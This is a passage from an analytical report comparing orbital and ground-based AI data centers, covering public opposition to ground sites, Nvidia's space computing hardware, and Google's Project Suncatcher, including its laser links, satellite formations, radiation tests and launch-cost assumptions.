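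Son's argument about timing is harder to answer. AI companies already sell the use of their models, so capacity that arrives in 2028 can earn money and help develop better models before cheaper capacity arrives in 2035. On this view, a company should build on the ground even if it is sure that orbit will eventually be the better choice. The same logic would favor orbit only if satellites became the faster way to add capacity, which would require Starship to fly far more often than it has so far.

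Like Altman, Son has a financial stake in data centers on the ground. SoftBank has committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and is a partner in Stargate. Its subsidiary SB Energy will collect the rent in Ohio, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to Deutscher. Gizmodo also cites analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, who had less at stake. They gave a 7% probability to their best case for SpaceX, in which reusable rockets and orbital data centers win a significant share of the computing market.

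### Is the ground running out?

Musk's case depends on demand outgrowing what companies can build on the ground. So far, construction is slow and contentious, but it has not stopped. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the total was much smaller.

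Companies would be unlikely to keep buying chips at this rate if they had nowhere to plug them in. But Epoch AI counts chips sold rather than chips running, and some may wait months for a building or a power connection. Better figures are hard to find. In *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) could not find out whether the United States was building more data centers in 2026 than in earlier years.

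The size of individual sites is easier to check. In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 946 megawatts. By November 18, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that Colossus 2 still led in computing power, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s against 818,000 at New Carlisle.

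Several planned sites are larger still. Kiplinger, also using Epoch AI's figures, expects the two largest AI data centers of 2030 to be OpenAI's in New Mexico and Shackelford County, each with more than four times the computing power Colossus 2 has today. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so large sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July accounted for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing.

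Goldman reports that the property company JLL counted more than 35 gigawatts of data centers under construction in North America in early 2026, and that customers had already claimed 92% of it. Only 1% of existing space was vacant, which suggests a tight market, though builders are still adding a lot. Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year, a pace no one has come close to on the ground or in orbit, is almost three times everything JLL found under construction.

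Electricity is the tightest constraint. PJM runs the grid across much of the eastern United States and holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available in future years. Its auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs for reliability, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A large data center that connects to such a grid without its own power supply makes the shortage worse.

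Many developers therefore plan to bring their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identified 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve data centers directly, enough to power 65% of American homes. Developers will probably not build all of these plants, but even half would supply more than 88 gigawatts. Renewable sources would provide less than 20% of the energy from plants dedicated to data centers by 2032.

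Data centers on the ground do harm the environment, a concern Musk raised in his memo. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's computing alone could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. Companies can apparently find enough fuel to keep expanding on the ground for some years, but it is less certain how long their neighbors and governments will let them.

### The votes against data centers

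Public opinion turned against data centers in 2026. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. By summer, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI collects both polls.

On November 3, voters voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

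The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data centers, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). Some states had already acted. By August, Texas, where OpenAI has three of its seven original sites, had placed a moratorium on new approvals. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus*, Industrial Info Resources expected the moratorium to have little effect and counted nearly $90 billion of data centers under construction in the state. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on very large data centers in July, and that the state has yet to decide whether the order covers a disputed 500-megawatt project.

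These votes support Musk's case better than the electricity figures do. In January, Axios reported that he and executives at other AI companies expected data centers on the ground to become politically toxic, and by November that had happened. Engineers can get around a slow grid with gas turbines, but the turbines produce the noise and pollution that neighbors object to.

OpenAI responded two days after the election by promising to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and to protect other customers if it cancels a project. It also promised to use less electricity when demand on the grid is highest, publish construction plans and noise estimates in advance, and stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials. OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments mandatory for the whole industry.

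Using less power at peak times could create the most new capacity. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that can use less in those hours needs fewer new power plants and lines. The operator gives up a little computing in return for an earlier connection. The other promises mostly concern money and trust, and they may not persuade people who do not want a data center nearby.

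A local vote also doesn't remove capacity from the country, because a developer that loses in one town can try another. Or it can build abroad, as one of the five most powerful data centers on Epoch AI's November list is in Malaysia. Panthalassa, a start-up that plans floating data centers powered by ocean waves, had raised $250 million by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Orbital data centers will have to compete with these alternatives as well as with the towns that voted no.

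New restrictions mostly threaten projects that have not yet received permission. Work had begun on all seven of OpenAI's original sites by April 2026, so most of their planned 9 gigawatts could still open by the end of 2028. Even so, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported on November 6 that OpenAI was discussing whether to change its capacity expectations for 2027.

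If opposition keeps spreading, the worst effects would probably come around 2029 and after, when sites that companies failed to get approved in 2026 and 2027 should have opened. Altman's forecast about this decade could then prove correct just as building on the ground became much harder. OpenAI would need somewhere else to put its chips, and would still have no rocket to launch them into orbit.

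## Nvidia: selling chips for space and for the ground

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells to people on both sides of this argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the industry should work on the ground first. On March 16, at the company's GTC conference in San Jose, he launched a line of computers for space.

Huang acknowledged that the technology was not ready. According to Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) launches Space Computing*, he said in his keynote, "We have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space," and added that Nvidia had "lots of great engineers working on it". TechBriefly's *NVIDIA unveils space computing platforms for orbital data centers* (2026) also listed high costs and limited access to rocket launches as obstacles.

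### The products and the first customers

Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Space Computing*, presented three products for spacecraft and one for analyzing satellite data on the ground:

| Product | Purpose | Availability in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Runs large AI models in orbital data centers and analyzes data from instruments in space | "At a later date" |
| IGX Thor | Processes sensor data and helps a spacecraft operate on its own | On sale |
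| Jetson Orin | Handles images, navigation and sensor data in a very small, low-power module | On sale |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Searches archives of satellite images on the ground | On sale |

Customers could not yet buy the Space-1 module, the product meant for orbital data centers. Nvidia said the module's Rubin GPU would provide up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100. Part of that gain comes from using less precise numbers. Rubin performs 50 quadrillion operations a second (50 petaflops) with four-bit numbers, while the H100 reaches about 2 petaflops with eight-bit numbers.

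Nvidia did not say how many processors the module contains. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that an image behind Huang seemed to show a pair of Vera Rubin chips, which might allow lockstep processing. In lockstep, two processors do the same calculation, and a mismatch between their results reveals an error caused by radiation. This makes the results more reliable but halves the available computing power.

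Nvidia named six customers: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet, Sophia Space and Starcloud. Only Aetherflux, which is developing solar power and computing in orbit, mentioned the Space-1 module in its statement. Kepler uses Jetson Orin to route data between its communications satellites, and Sophia Space is building it into computing platforms that customers can use in orbit. Planet wanted faster analysis of the images it takes of Earth every day. Of the six, Starcloud had the plans most like SpaceX's, and it had already flown one of Nvidia's data center chips.

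### What one H100 showed

Nvidia's processors have worked in orbit since 2018, according to *NVIDIA Space Computing Platform Expands Computing in Orbit* (Nvidia, 2026). They range from small Jetson modules to the H100 on Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1, which launched in November 2025. The H100 trained a very small language model there with nanoGPT, a program popular for teaching, and ran Google's Gemma. Gemma is a separate family from Google's Gemini, with smaller models that anyone can download, although Particle News' *Nvidia debuts space ready AI module* calls the model on Starcloud-1 a version of Gemini.

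The demonstration showed that an ordinary data center chip can survive a launch and do both training and inference in orbit, though it tested both on a very small scale. NanoGPT's standard recipe produces a model with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, more than 3,000 times as many. Gemma models are larger than nanoGPT's, but even one with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of one H100.

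| | Starcloud-1 | SpaceX's AI1, as planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 | 72 |
| Power | Up to 0.7 kW for the GPU | 160–210 kW on average |
| GPU memory | 80 GB | About 20,700 GB |

An H100 uses at most 700 watts. A radiator at 57 °C could shed that much heat from about 0.6 square meters of panel, so Starcloud did not have to solve the cooling problem that AI1 presents. AI1 would need roughly 230 to 300 times as much power as one H100. About 1.4 million H100s at full load would use one gigawatt.

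Training on a single chip also doesn't require satellites to exchange data quickly. Starcloud plans to test a cluster of processors, along with its own power and cooling systems, on Starcloud-2 in 2027. The company has applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites, but Starcloud-2 will provide better evidence of whether its design works at a larger scale.

### SpaceX chooses Nvidia

SpaceX said on August 4 that it was designing AI1's computing payload with Nvidia, according to Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. On SpaceX's earnings call that day, Musk called Vera Rubin "the best architecture" and said, "So we're exclusive to Nvidia" (quoted at greater length in Starlust's *SpaceX and Nvidia join hands for the orbital launch*). Leong's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (2026) also described the hardware commitment as exclusive.

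The exclusivity may not last, because SpaceX designed AI1 to take any manufacturer's chips and intends to make its own at Terafab. Helping to design the first satellites gives Nvidia a chance to become the standard supplier before SpaceX has its own chips.

On August 24, Nvidia's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPU* (2026) added that SpaceXAI, as SpaceX now calls its AI business, would base the first Starmind satellite on an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors, which prepare data, run software and coordinate the GPUs' work. The connections between the chips let them work like one giant computer, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*.

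Most of that announcement concerned data centers on the ground, even though SpaceXAI was the customer most committed to orbit. The company was buying Vera processors to run AI agents on Earth and expanding its Vera Rubin systems there "toward gigawatts of computing capacity".

The same day, Musk wrote on X that the space version would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028", as quoted by KOCPC. That schedule makes his forecast of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 even less plausible. SpaceX said it would launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027, at least six months earlier, so either the prototypes are late or they will fly without the finished Nvidia system.

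### Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia announced the adapted rack on December 1 under the name Kyber Galaxy. In the announcement, Musk said, "The most economically compelling place to put compute will be space." Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, spoke of expanding computing beyond Earth and made no claim about cost.

| | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|
| Processors | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors |
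| Peak performance | 3.6 exaflops (3,600 petaflops) with four-bit numbers |
| Mass | About 0.5 tonnes, a third of the ground version |
| Cooling | Liquid loops that carry heat to unfolding radiators |
| Power | Not disclosed |
| Date | Launch planned for 2027, with no firm delivery date |

The ground rack links its processors with cables. In Kyber Galaxy, 18 processor blades and nine network-switch blades instead plug into a shared board called a midplane, which saves space and weight. Nvidia also designed the system to recover when radiation flips a bit in a chip, and chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*.

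The lower mass partly answers Matt Garman's objection that server racks are too heavy to launch economically. If the ground version weighs about 1.5 tonnes, cutting that to a third would save about a tonne per satellite. Musk's plan for 833,000 satellites a year would then need about 8,300 fewer Starship V3 flights annually. But the one-third figure is still a target, and it applies only to the computer, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out. A half-tonne computer would take up about a quarter of the total mass implied by SpaceX's June figures for AI1, leaving the rest for the solar arrays, radiator, lasers and structure.

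Nvidia's figure of 3.6 exaflops for 72 GPUs works out to 50 petaflops each, exactly the peak that SiliconANGLE gives for Rubin. The figure therefore makes no allowance for chips slowing down when the radiator cannot keep up. The 14% slowdown that Gaalema and colleagues estimated for hotter coolant would reduce it to about 3.1 exaflops. Nvidia has published no figure for sustained performance in orbit.

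TechSpot notes that it is hard to judge how large the radiators must be without a power figure for Kyber Galaxy. SpaceX had increased AI1's power by October, possibly because of the Rubin chips, so the higher figure is a rough guide. Nvidia says on its product page that partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch, so it is now mostly up to SpaceX to solve the problem Huang raised in March.

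The amount of memory is an advantage for inference. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so the 72 together have about 20.7 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so one satellite could run a very large model for many users at once, without the delay that Wang and colleagues calculated for models split between satellites.

Nvidia began shipping the ground version earlier in 2026, so the design will be more than a year old if the satellite launches on Musk's schedule. TechSpot found no named customer besides SpaceX. Nvidia and SpaceX expect to produce a reference design for others, and Nvidia also offers a smaller version based on its NVL4 system. Nvidia's page no longer lists the Space-1 module among its orbital products, which suggests that Kyber Galaxy has replaced it.

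### Processing satellite data in orbit

Buck described two uses for Kyber Galaxy: adding inference capacity for people on Earth and processing data near the satellites that collect it. The two uses have very different economics, and TechSpot considers the second "more concrete".

Satellites that photograph Earth can often record more than they can send down. Suppose a satellite collects 1,000 gigabytes of images a day and can transmit one gigabit per second, but only while passing over a ground station. If it makes eight passes a day of eight minutes each, it can send 480 gigabytes, so more than half of its images arrive late or never reach the ground.

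A small processor on board could recognize clouds, which cover about two thirds of Earth at any time. If the satellite discarded the cloudy two thirds of its images, the remaining 333 gigabytes would fit into the day's transmissions. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 satellite has already used AI this way, as Li and colleagues describe. With a more capable model, a satellite could detect a flood or a wildfire and send an alert of a few kilobytes before the full image.

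An operator that discards data may lose images it needs, for example if a model mistakes smoke for cloud. GeekRadar reports that the European Space Agency made the input images from its newer satellite, Φsat-2, available to users, partly because developers could learn from reworking them. Researchers also compare new images with old ones, so much of the data still has to go to archives on the ground. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 for work on those archives.

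Using an orbital data center to serve people on Earth adds a trip up to the satellite and back down. A chatbot question and its answer usually take up only a few kilobytes, which already travel cheaply over the internet. A data center on the ground can do the same job, so the orbital one has to cost less or provide capacity sooner. A processor on an imaging satellite has a different advantage, since it reduces the data that must be sent over a slow and expensive radio link.

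It also needs very little power. An ordinary satellite can power and cool a Jetson AGX Orin, a larger module in the Jetson Orin family that uses at most about 60 watts. Planet already flies this module on its Pelican satellites and plans to put the newer Jetson Thor on its next generation of satellites. Five hundred imaging satellites with one AGX Orin each would use 30 kilowatts in total, a quarter of what even the original AI1 design would supply to its chips. Companies can enter this market without Starship, a new kind of radiator or thousands of identical satellites.

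New Space Economy's *NVIDIA Space Computing Brings Accelerated AI Into the Space Economy* (2026) also places the near-term value in onboard processing, image analysis and autonomous spacecraft operation. It reports that the press liked Nvidia's hardware but doubted the economics of orbital data centers. The full title of *Orbital data centers*, an October analysis by the trade publication DCD, ends with "Or just distributed LEO compute?", where LEO means low Earth orbit. "Distributed compute" describes the nearer market well, since it consists of many satellites each doing a modest amount of work.

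Buck's argument for putting a whole rack near the satellites is weaker than the argument for putting a small processor on each one. An imaging satellite would need a laser or fast radio link to send its raw images to AI1, and with that link it could often send them to the ground through a communications network instead. AI1 would help most when a job needs a large model and an answer within minutes, or when the network's connections to the ground are full. Few satellites would be in either situation often enough to keep 72 GPUs busy, so a constellation of AI1s would still depend on customers on Earth.

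### Running a service in orbit

In their August 2026 survey, Li and colleagues distinguish AI that helps a satellite do its job from AI infrastructure in space. A single cloud detector running on a satellite is the first kind. Infrastructure requires operators to install and update models remotely, schedule work, watch for faults and recover from them, across satellites with different amounts of power and different contact with the ground. They find that existing projects have demonstrated parts of this, but nobody has put together a complete system.

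One of those parts is updating software. The researchers tested a method called SateLight on BUPT-2, a Chinese research satellite. SateLight sends the changes to a program, and the satellite rebuilds the new version. It cut transmission time by an average of 57% and as much as 91%, and every update arrived correctly. This matters for AI because developers improve their models far more often than operators can launch new satellites.

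Another experiment used a model that answers questions about images while keeping track of earlier exchanges. Heat sometimes forced the satellite to interrupt the work, and the system then had to restart the processor and recover what the model had been doing. Data centers on the ground have similar software for failures, but running short of cooling is not part of their normal operation.

The survey predicts that, in the near term, satellites will do work that is urgent or saves bandwidth, while training, checking models, combining results and long-term storage stay on the ground. It describes SpaceX's and Axiom's plans for orbital data centers as "visions or reported plans" that do not prove large ones are practical. The survey predates Nvidia's announcement of Kyber Galaxy, but that computer has not yet flown, so it does not change the assessment.

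### What a supplier risks

Nvidia can make money whether Musk or Altman is right about timing. If orbital data centers become cheap in 2028, SpaceX will need 72 GPUs for every satellite and new ones when the satellites wear out. If that takes until the 2040s, AI companies will keep buying the same chips for data centers on the ground. Development costs are also limited, because Kyber Galaxy uses processors and software that Nvidia had already created for ground use. Nvidia's announcements are therefore weak evidence about when orbital data centers will become profitable, although they show that SpaceX can get suitable chips.

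Orbital data centers could succeed without benefiting Nvidia, because SpaceX could switch to chips from Terafab and Google plans to fly its own. This gives Nvidia a reason to enter the market early, even if it expects the market to stay small for years.

Nvidia's commitments on the ground are much larger. It is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's Ohio campus, enough capacity for about $109 billion of computing hardware at Forethought's price. At the same price, hardware for a thousand AI1 satellites of 120 kilowatts each would cost about $3 billion. Nvidia has offered no comparable guarantee in its space announcements, where it says that many of the products will be offered only on a "when-and-if-available basis".

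Nvidia's approach makes it easier for an AI company to wait before building in orbit. Developers can use the same programming tools on the ground and in orbit, so a company that builds on the ground now should be able to move some of its inference to orbit later without rewriting everything. But orbit would relieve only a shortage of power. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, every rack that SpaceX launches will leave one fewer for data centers on the ground.

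## Google: prototypes before a commitment

Google's position is between Musk's and Altman's. It expects computing in orbit to become affordable eventually, has published much of its engineering, and put a small test satellite into orbit on October 1, 2026. But it has not announced a constellation or a date for one. *Meet Project Suncatcher*, Google's announcement of November 4, 2025, called the work a "research moonshot" and compared it to the company's projects on self-driving cars and quantum computers.

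Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed on Fox News in December 2025 how to have data centers in space "one day", though Rogelberg (2026), writing in Fortune, took him to mean that Google would soon begin building them. Google would first send "tiny, tiny racks" of chips into orbit in early 2027, as quoted in Particle.news' *Google Sets 2027 Launch for Space-Based AI Testbeds Under Project Suncatcher*. Pichai thought that people would see orbit as a normal place to build data centers in about a decade, or around 2035, the early end of Bezos's range.

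Travis Beals, who leads the project, was more cautious on the day of the launch. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), he thought it would take more than five years for orbit to become the cheaper option and expected some kinds of computing to stay on the ground for a long time.

### One satellite in orbit, two to follow

The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centers. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google built the satellite with Planet and that it shared a SpaceX Falcon 9 with other customers' satellites. Before launch, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes to imitate a rocket's vibration and tested it in a vacuum chamber.

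The satellite's solar panels generate at most one kilowatt, less than a hundredth of what SpaceX plans for AI1. As a result, it can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). NPR gives 15 minutes and says heat is the limit. Either way, the satellite cannot yet show that Google can cool a full load of chips continuously. Beals said the radiators were among the satellite's heaviest parts.

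After three weeks of checks, the satellite ran Google's Gemma 4 model in late October and sent a haiku to the ground. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, described this as the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit". The claim is limited to TPUs because Starcloud had already run a Gemma model in orbit on an Nvidia chip.

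Google had planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test both the chips and a laser link, according to 9to5Google. Instead, it launched one satellite early to test the chips. If they hold up, it will launch two linked satellites with more power in 2027.

### Why short distances allow fast links

Google's researchers prefer many small satellites to one enormous spacecraft, which robots or astronauts would have to assemble in orbit. The chips on separate satellites must then exchange data by laser, and a laser beam spreads as it travels.

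Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a 5-watt laser beam sent through a telescope 10 centimeters across spreads to a radius of at least 95 meters after 5,000 km. An identical telescope at the other end collects at most 1.6 microwatts, less than a millionth of the light.

The light that arrives over 5,000 km is too weak for the equipment Google wants to use. Its design uses optics like those in ordinary data centers to send 24 colors of infrared light through one telescope. Each color carries 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9,600. Each also needs about 10 microwatts at the receiver, so together they need about 240 microwatts, roughly 150 times what arrives over that distance.

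At 300 km, the telescope collects about 278 times as much light as at 5,000 km, because the light received falls with the square of the distance ((5,000 ÷ 300)² ≈ 278). It receives about 440 microwatts, which is enough with some margin.

One fast link therefore does not require a tight cluster. Google wants its satellites much closer together because short distances also leave room for more beams. Over a few kilometers, a beam can stay about as narrow as the telescope that sent it, and the researchers estimate how far with this formula:

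range = π × (beam radius)² ÷ wavelength

For a beam with a radius of 5 centimeters and a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, the range is about 5 km. Halving the radius cuts the range to a quarter, but four of the smaller telescopes fit in the same space, and each can carry its own 9,600 gigabits per second.

NPR reports that Google eventually wants dozens of TPUs on each satellite. The last column of the table assumes 32, all sharing one link.

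| Link | Distance | Speed (gigabits per second) | Share per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest commercial laser links | Up to about 5,400 km | 100 | 3 |
| Google's laboratory test | A short path on a bench | 800 | 25 |
| Google's design, one beam | Up to about 300 km | 9,600 | 300 |
| Google's design, four beams | 1.25 km | 38,400 | 1,200 |
| Google's design, 16 beams | 0.32 km | 153,600 | 4,800 |

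Each chip in Google's data centers on the ground exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second. One beam of the proposed kind would roughly match that rate, while the best commercial links would provide about a hundredth of it.

The laboratory test reached one twelfth of the speed planned for a single beam. It used off-the-shelf parts, which suggests that the optics are not the main difficulty, but the equipment was stationary. To link two satellites 5 km apart, each beam would have to land within about 5 millimeters of its target. Commercial laser terminals already point this accurately over much longer distances.

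### Why training needs fast links and inference mostly does not

If each satellite holds a copy of a model and trains it on different examples, the satellites have to average their corrections to the model at the end of every step before any can start the next. A model with 50 billion parameters has 50 billion corrections, which take up 100 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Sending those corrections once takes eight seconds over a 100-gigabit link and less than a tenth of a second over one of Google's proposed beams. Over 100,000 training steps, the 100-gigabit link would add more than nine days, and the beam would add a little over two hours. Real training systems send the data more than once, but they can avoid some of the delay by sending while the chips are still computing.

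Inference needs much less. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, which even the slow link can send in half a microsecond.

This explains much of the difference between Google's design and SpaceX's. SpaceX intends its satellites for jobs like inference, and each can hold a very large model on its own. Google wants a cluster that performs roughly as well as a data center on the ground, including for training. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange data less often. If those methods work for the largest models, Google could fly its satellites farther apart.

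### How the cluster holds its shape

In Google's worked example, 81 satellites fly in a flat square grid at an altitude of 650 km, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart, closer together than any constellation has flown.

The satellites don't need to fire their thrusters constantly to stay in formation, because all 81 take the same time to circle Earth. That time depends on the length of the orbit's long axis, which Google makes the same for every satellite. Each one completes an orbit in about 98 minutes and returns to the same place in the cluster.

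Between those returns, the satellites move around each other. The outer ones follow slightly elongated orbits, so they are sometimes lower than the center of the cluster and sometimes higher. They move faster when they are lower, which carries them ahead of the center, and fall behind when they are higher. Seen from the center, a satellite at the edge traces an ellipse, rising and sinking by 500 meters and moving ahead and back by one kilometer. The shape of the whole cluster goes through two cycles per orbit.

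This pattern does not repeat exactly, because Earth has an atmosphere and is not a perfect sphere. The equatorial bulge that keeps the orbit on the day-night line also pulls slightly differently on each satellite. The researchers compensate for most of this by changing the proportions of the ellipse from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. Thrusters must correct the remaining drift, which requires a speed change of less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer between a satellite and the center. Over five years, a satellite at the edge would need to change its speed by at most 15 meters per second, which takes little fuel.

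These results come from simulations. A satellite whose thrusters failed would slowly drift toward its neighbors, and the others would have to move out of its way. Google proposes flight-control software based on machine learning to keep the satellites in formation and prevent collisions. The two satellites planned for 2027 will test a link, but a test with two satellites cannot show whether 81 can avoid each other for years.

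The cluster would also be small by the standards of AI companies. If each satellite generated 28 kilowatts, as Google estimates for one of SpaceX's internet satellites, the cluster's 81 satellites would supply 2.3 megawatts. One gigawatt would take about 440 such clusters. Doubling a cluster's radius would make room for four times as many satellites at the same spacing.

### What radiation does to the chips

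Over time, radiation leaves electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can permanently damage the chip. A single particle of radiation can also change a stored bit from 0 to 1, or crash a program, without harming the chip. Engineers measure accumulated radiation in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram.

Google's researchers tested both effects on Trillium, a recent TPU, and its host server. They used a beam of 67-million-electron-volt protons from a particle accelerator at the University of California, Davis. They fitted heat sinks so the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below so the largest heat sink would not block it. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model while the protons passed through it. At its strongest setting, the beam delivered the dose of a five-year mission in 45 seconds.

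In the orbit Google wants, a chip would receive about 750 rads over five years, or 150 a year. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show problems, at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose any chip received, and no chip failed permanently from accumulated radiation.

Lasting damage therefore looks manageable over five years, but the estimate assumes shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. Aluminum that thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, which adds to launch costs. Gaalema and colleagues could not rely on the same margin, because their satellite of thin panels has only a layer of plastic for protection.

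Single errors are a bigger concern. The table shows how many to expect in orbit at 150 rads a year, based on the rates measured in the beam.

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected frequency in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result that the chip does not detect | 17 rads | 9 a year per chip |
| A memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year per chip |
| A crash caused by the host server's memory | 400 rads | One every 2.7 years |
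| A crash caused by the host server's processor | 450 rads | One every 3 years |
| A crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | One every 33 years |

An undetected error during inference usually spoils at most one answer, so the researchers are not very worried about such errors. They estimate one error in three million inferences, assuming one inference per second. A chip that took longer on each request would have a higher error rate per answer.

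During training, changing one of the bits that set a number's scale can make the number enormously larger, and averaging then spreads the error to every copy of the model. With 32 chips on each of its 81 satellites, Google's cluster would have an undetected error about every 23 minutes and an uncorrectable memory error about once an hour. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on more than six times as many chips, had one interruption every three hours from all causes.

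Operators can save the model's state often, repeat some calculations to check them, and return to an earlier copy when something looks wrong. These measures use computing time, and Google's researchers have not yet worked out how much they would use during a training run in orbit.

The satellite now in orbit will be a weak test of these rates. Even if it ran one TPU for 20 minutes on every orbit for a year, it would have only about two undetected errors at the rates in the table. In that year it would receive about 150 rads, far below the dose at which the memory began to fail. The mission will provide more evidence about vibration and heat, and Google will need more chips or longer runs to confirm its radiation estimates.

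### The $200 assumption

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their launch price of about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s on SpaceX's history. The company's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. They start from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was about $1,800 and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes:

price = $1,800 × 0.8^(number of doublings)

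Reaching $200 would take nearly ten doublings, or about another 370,000 tonnes. The researchers calculate that this would require 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, an average of 180 a year for ten years. But Starship V3 is designed to lift 100 tonnes, so it would have to fly about 370 times a year, more than twice SpaceX's total for all its rockets in 2025. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would fall to about $300.

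The projection also depends on demand, because the researchers think SpaceX is unlikely to launch so much mass unless other companies build large constellations too. They suggest that orbital data centers could be among them. This makes the argument partly circular, since cheap launches depend on demand from projects that are waiting for cheap launches. SpaceX can get around this by launching its own satellites, as it did with Starlink.

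A second estimate starts from the cost of Starship. If SpaceX reused each part ten times, a launch might cost the company $60 per kilogram or less. At the highest estimates of SpaceX's profit margin, around 75%, customers would pay just under $250. Google therefore depends on SpaceX both to reuse Starship and to pass on some of the savings. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX's launch costs have already fallen to about $1,000 per kilogram, and puts the current price of a reusable Falcon 9 launch at $3,600 per kilogram.

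At $200 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt of solar capacity would cost about $810 a year over a satellite's five-year life. Data centers in the United States pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so orbit could still be more expensive overall. The researchers say they have not done a full economic study. Google concluded only that basic physics and "insurmountable economic barriers" do not rule the idea out, a much weaker claim than Musk's forecast that space will be the cheapest place for AI by 2029.

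### Small tests and spending on the ground

Meanwhile, Google is spending heavily on the ground. In May 2026, Pichai said that demand for its AI services exceeded supply and that he expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, more than six times the 2022 figure. Google has not published a budget for Suncatcher. So far it has one satellite in space, which can run one chip at a time.

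Some people at Google are more skeptical than Beals. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported in November that Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs energy for Google's data centers worldwide, thought building in orbit might be as much as 100 times more expensive than building on the ground. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said.

Launch prices alone cannot explain a factor of 100. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching one gigawatt of satellites with the same mass per watt as SpaceX's internet satellites would cost about $74 billion. That is less than three times Forethought's price for the computing hardware. Corio's upper limit may suit a small prototype better than a factory-built fleet.

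Corio also said that the United States has enough power and the real delays come from permits and studies for grid connections. This weakens Musk's claim that electricity is running out, but not his argument that building on the ground is too slow. Google is trying to shorten the wait by paying in advance for grid upgrades in more than nine states.

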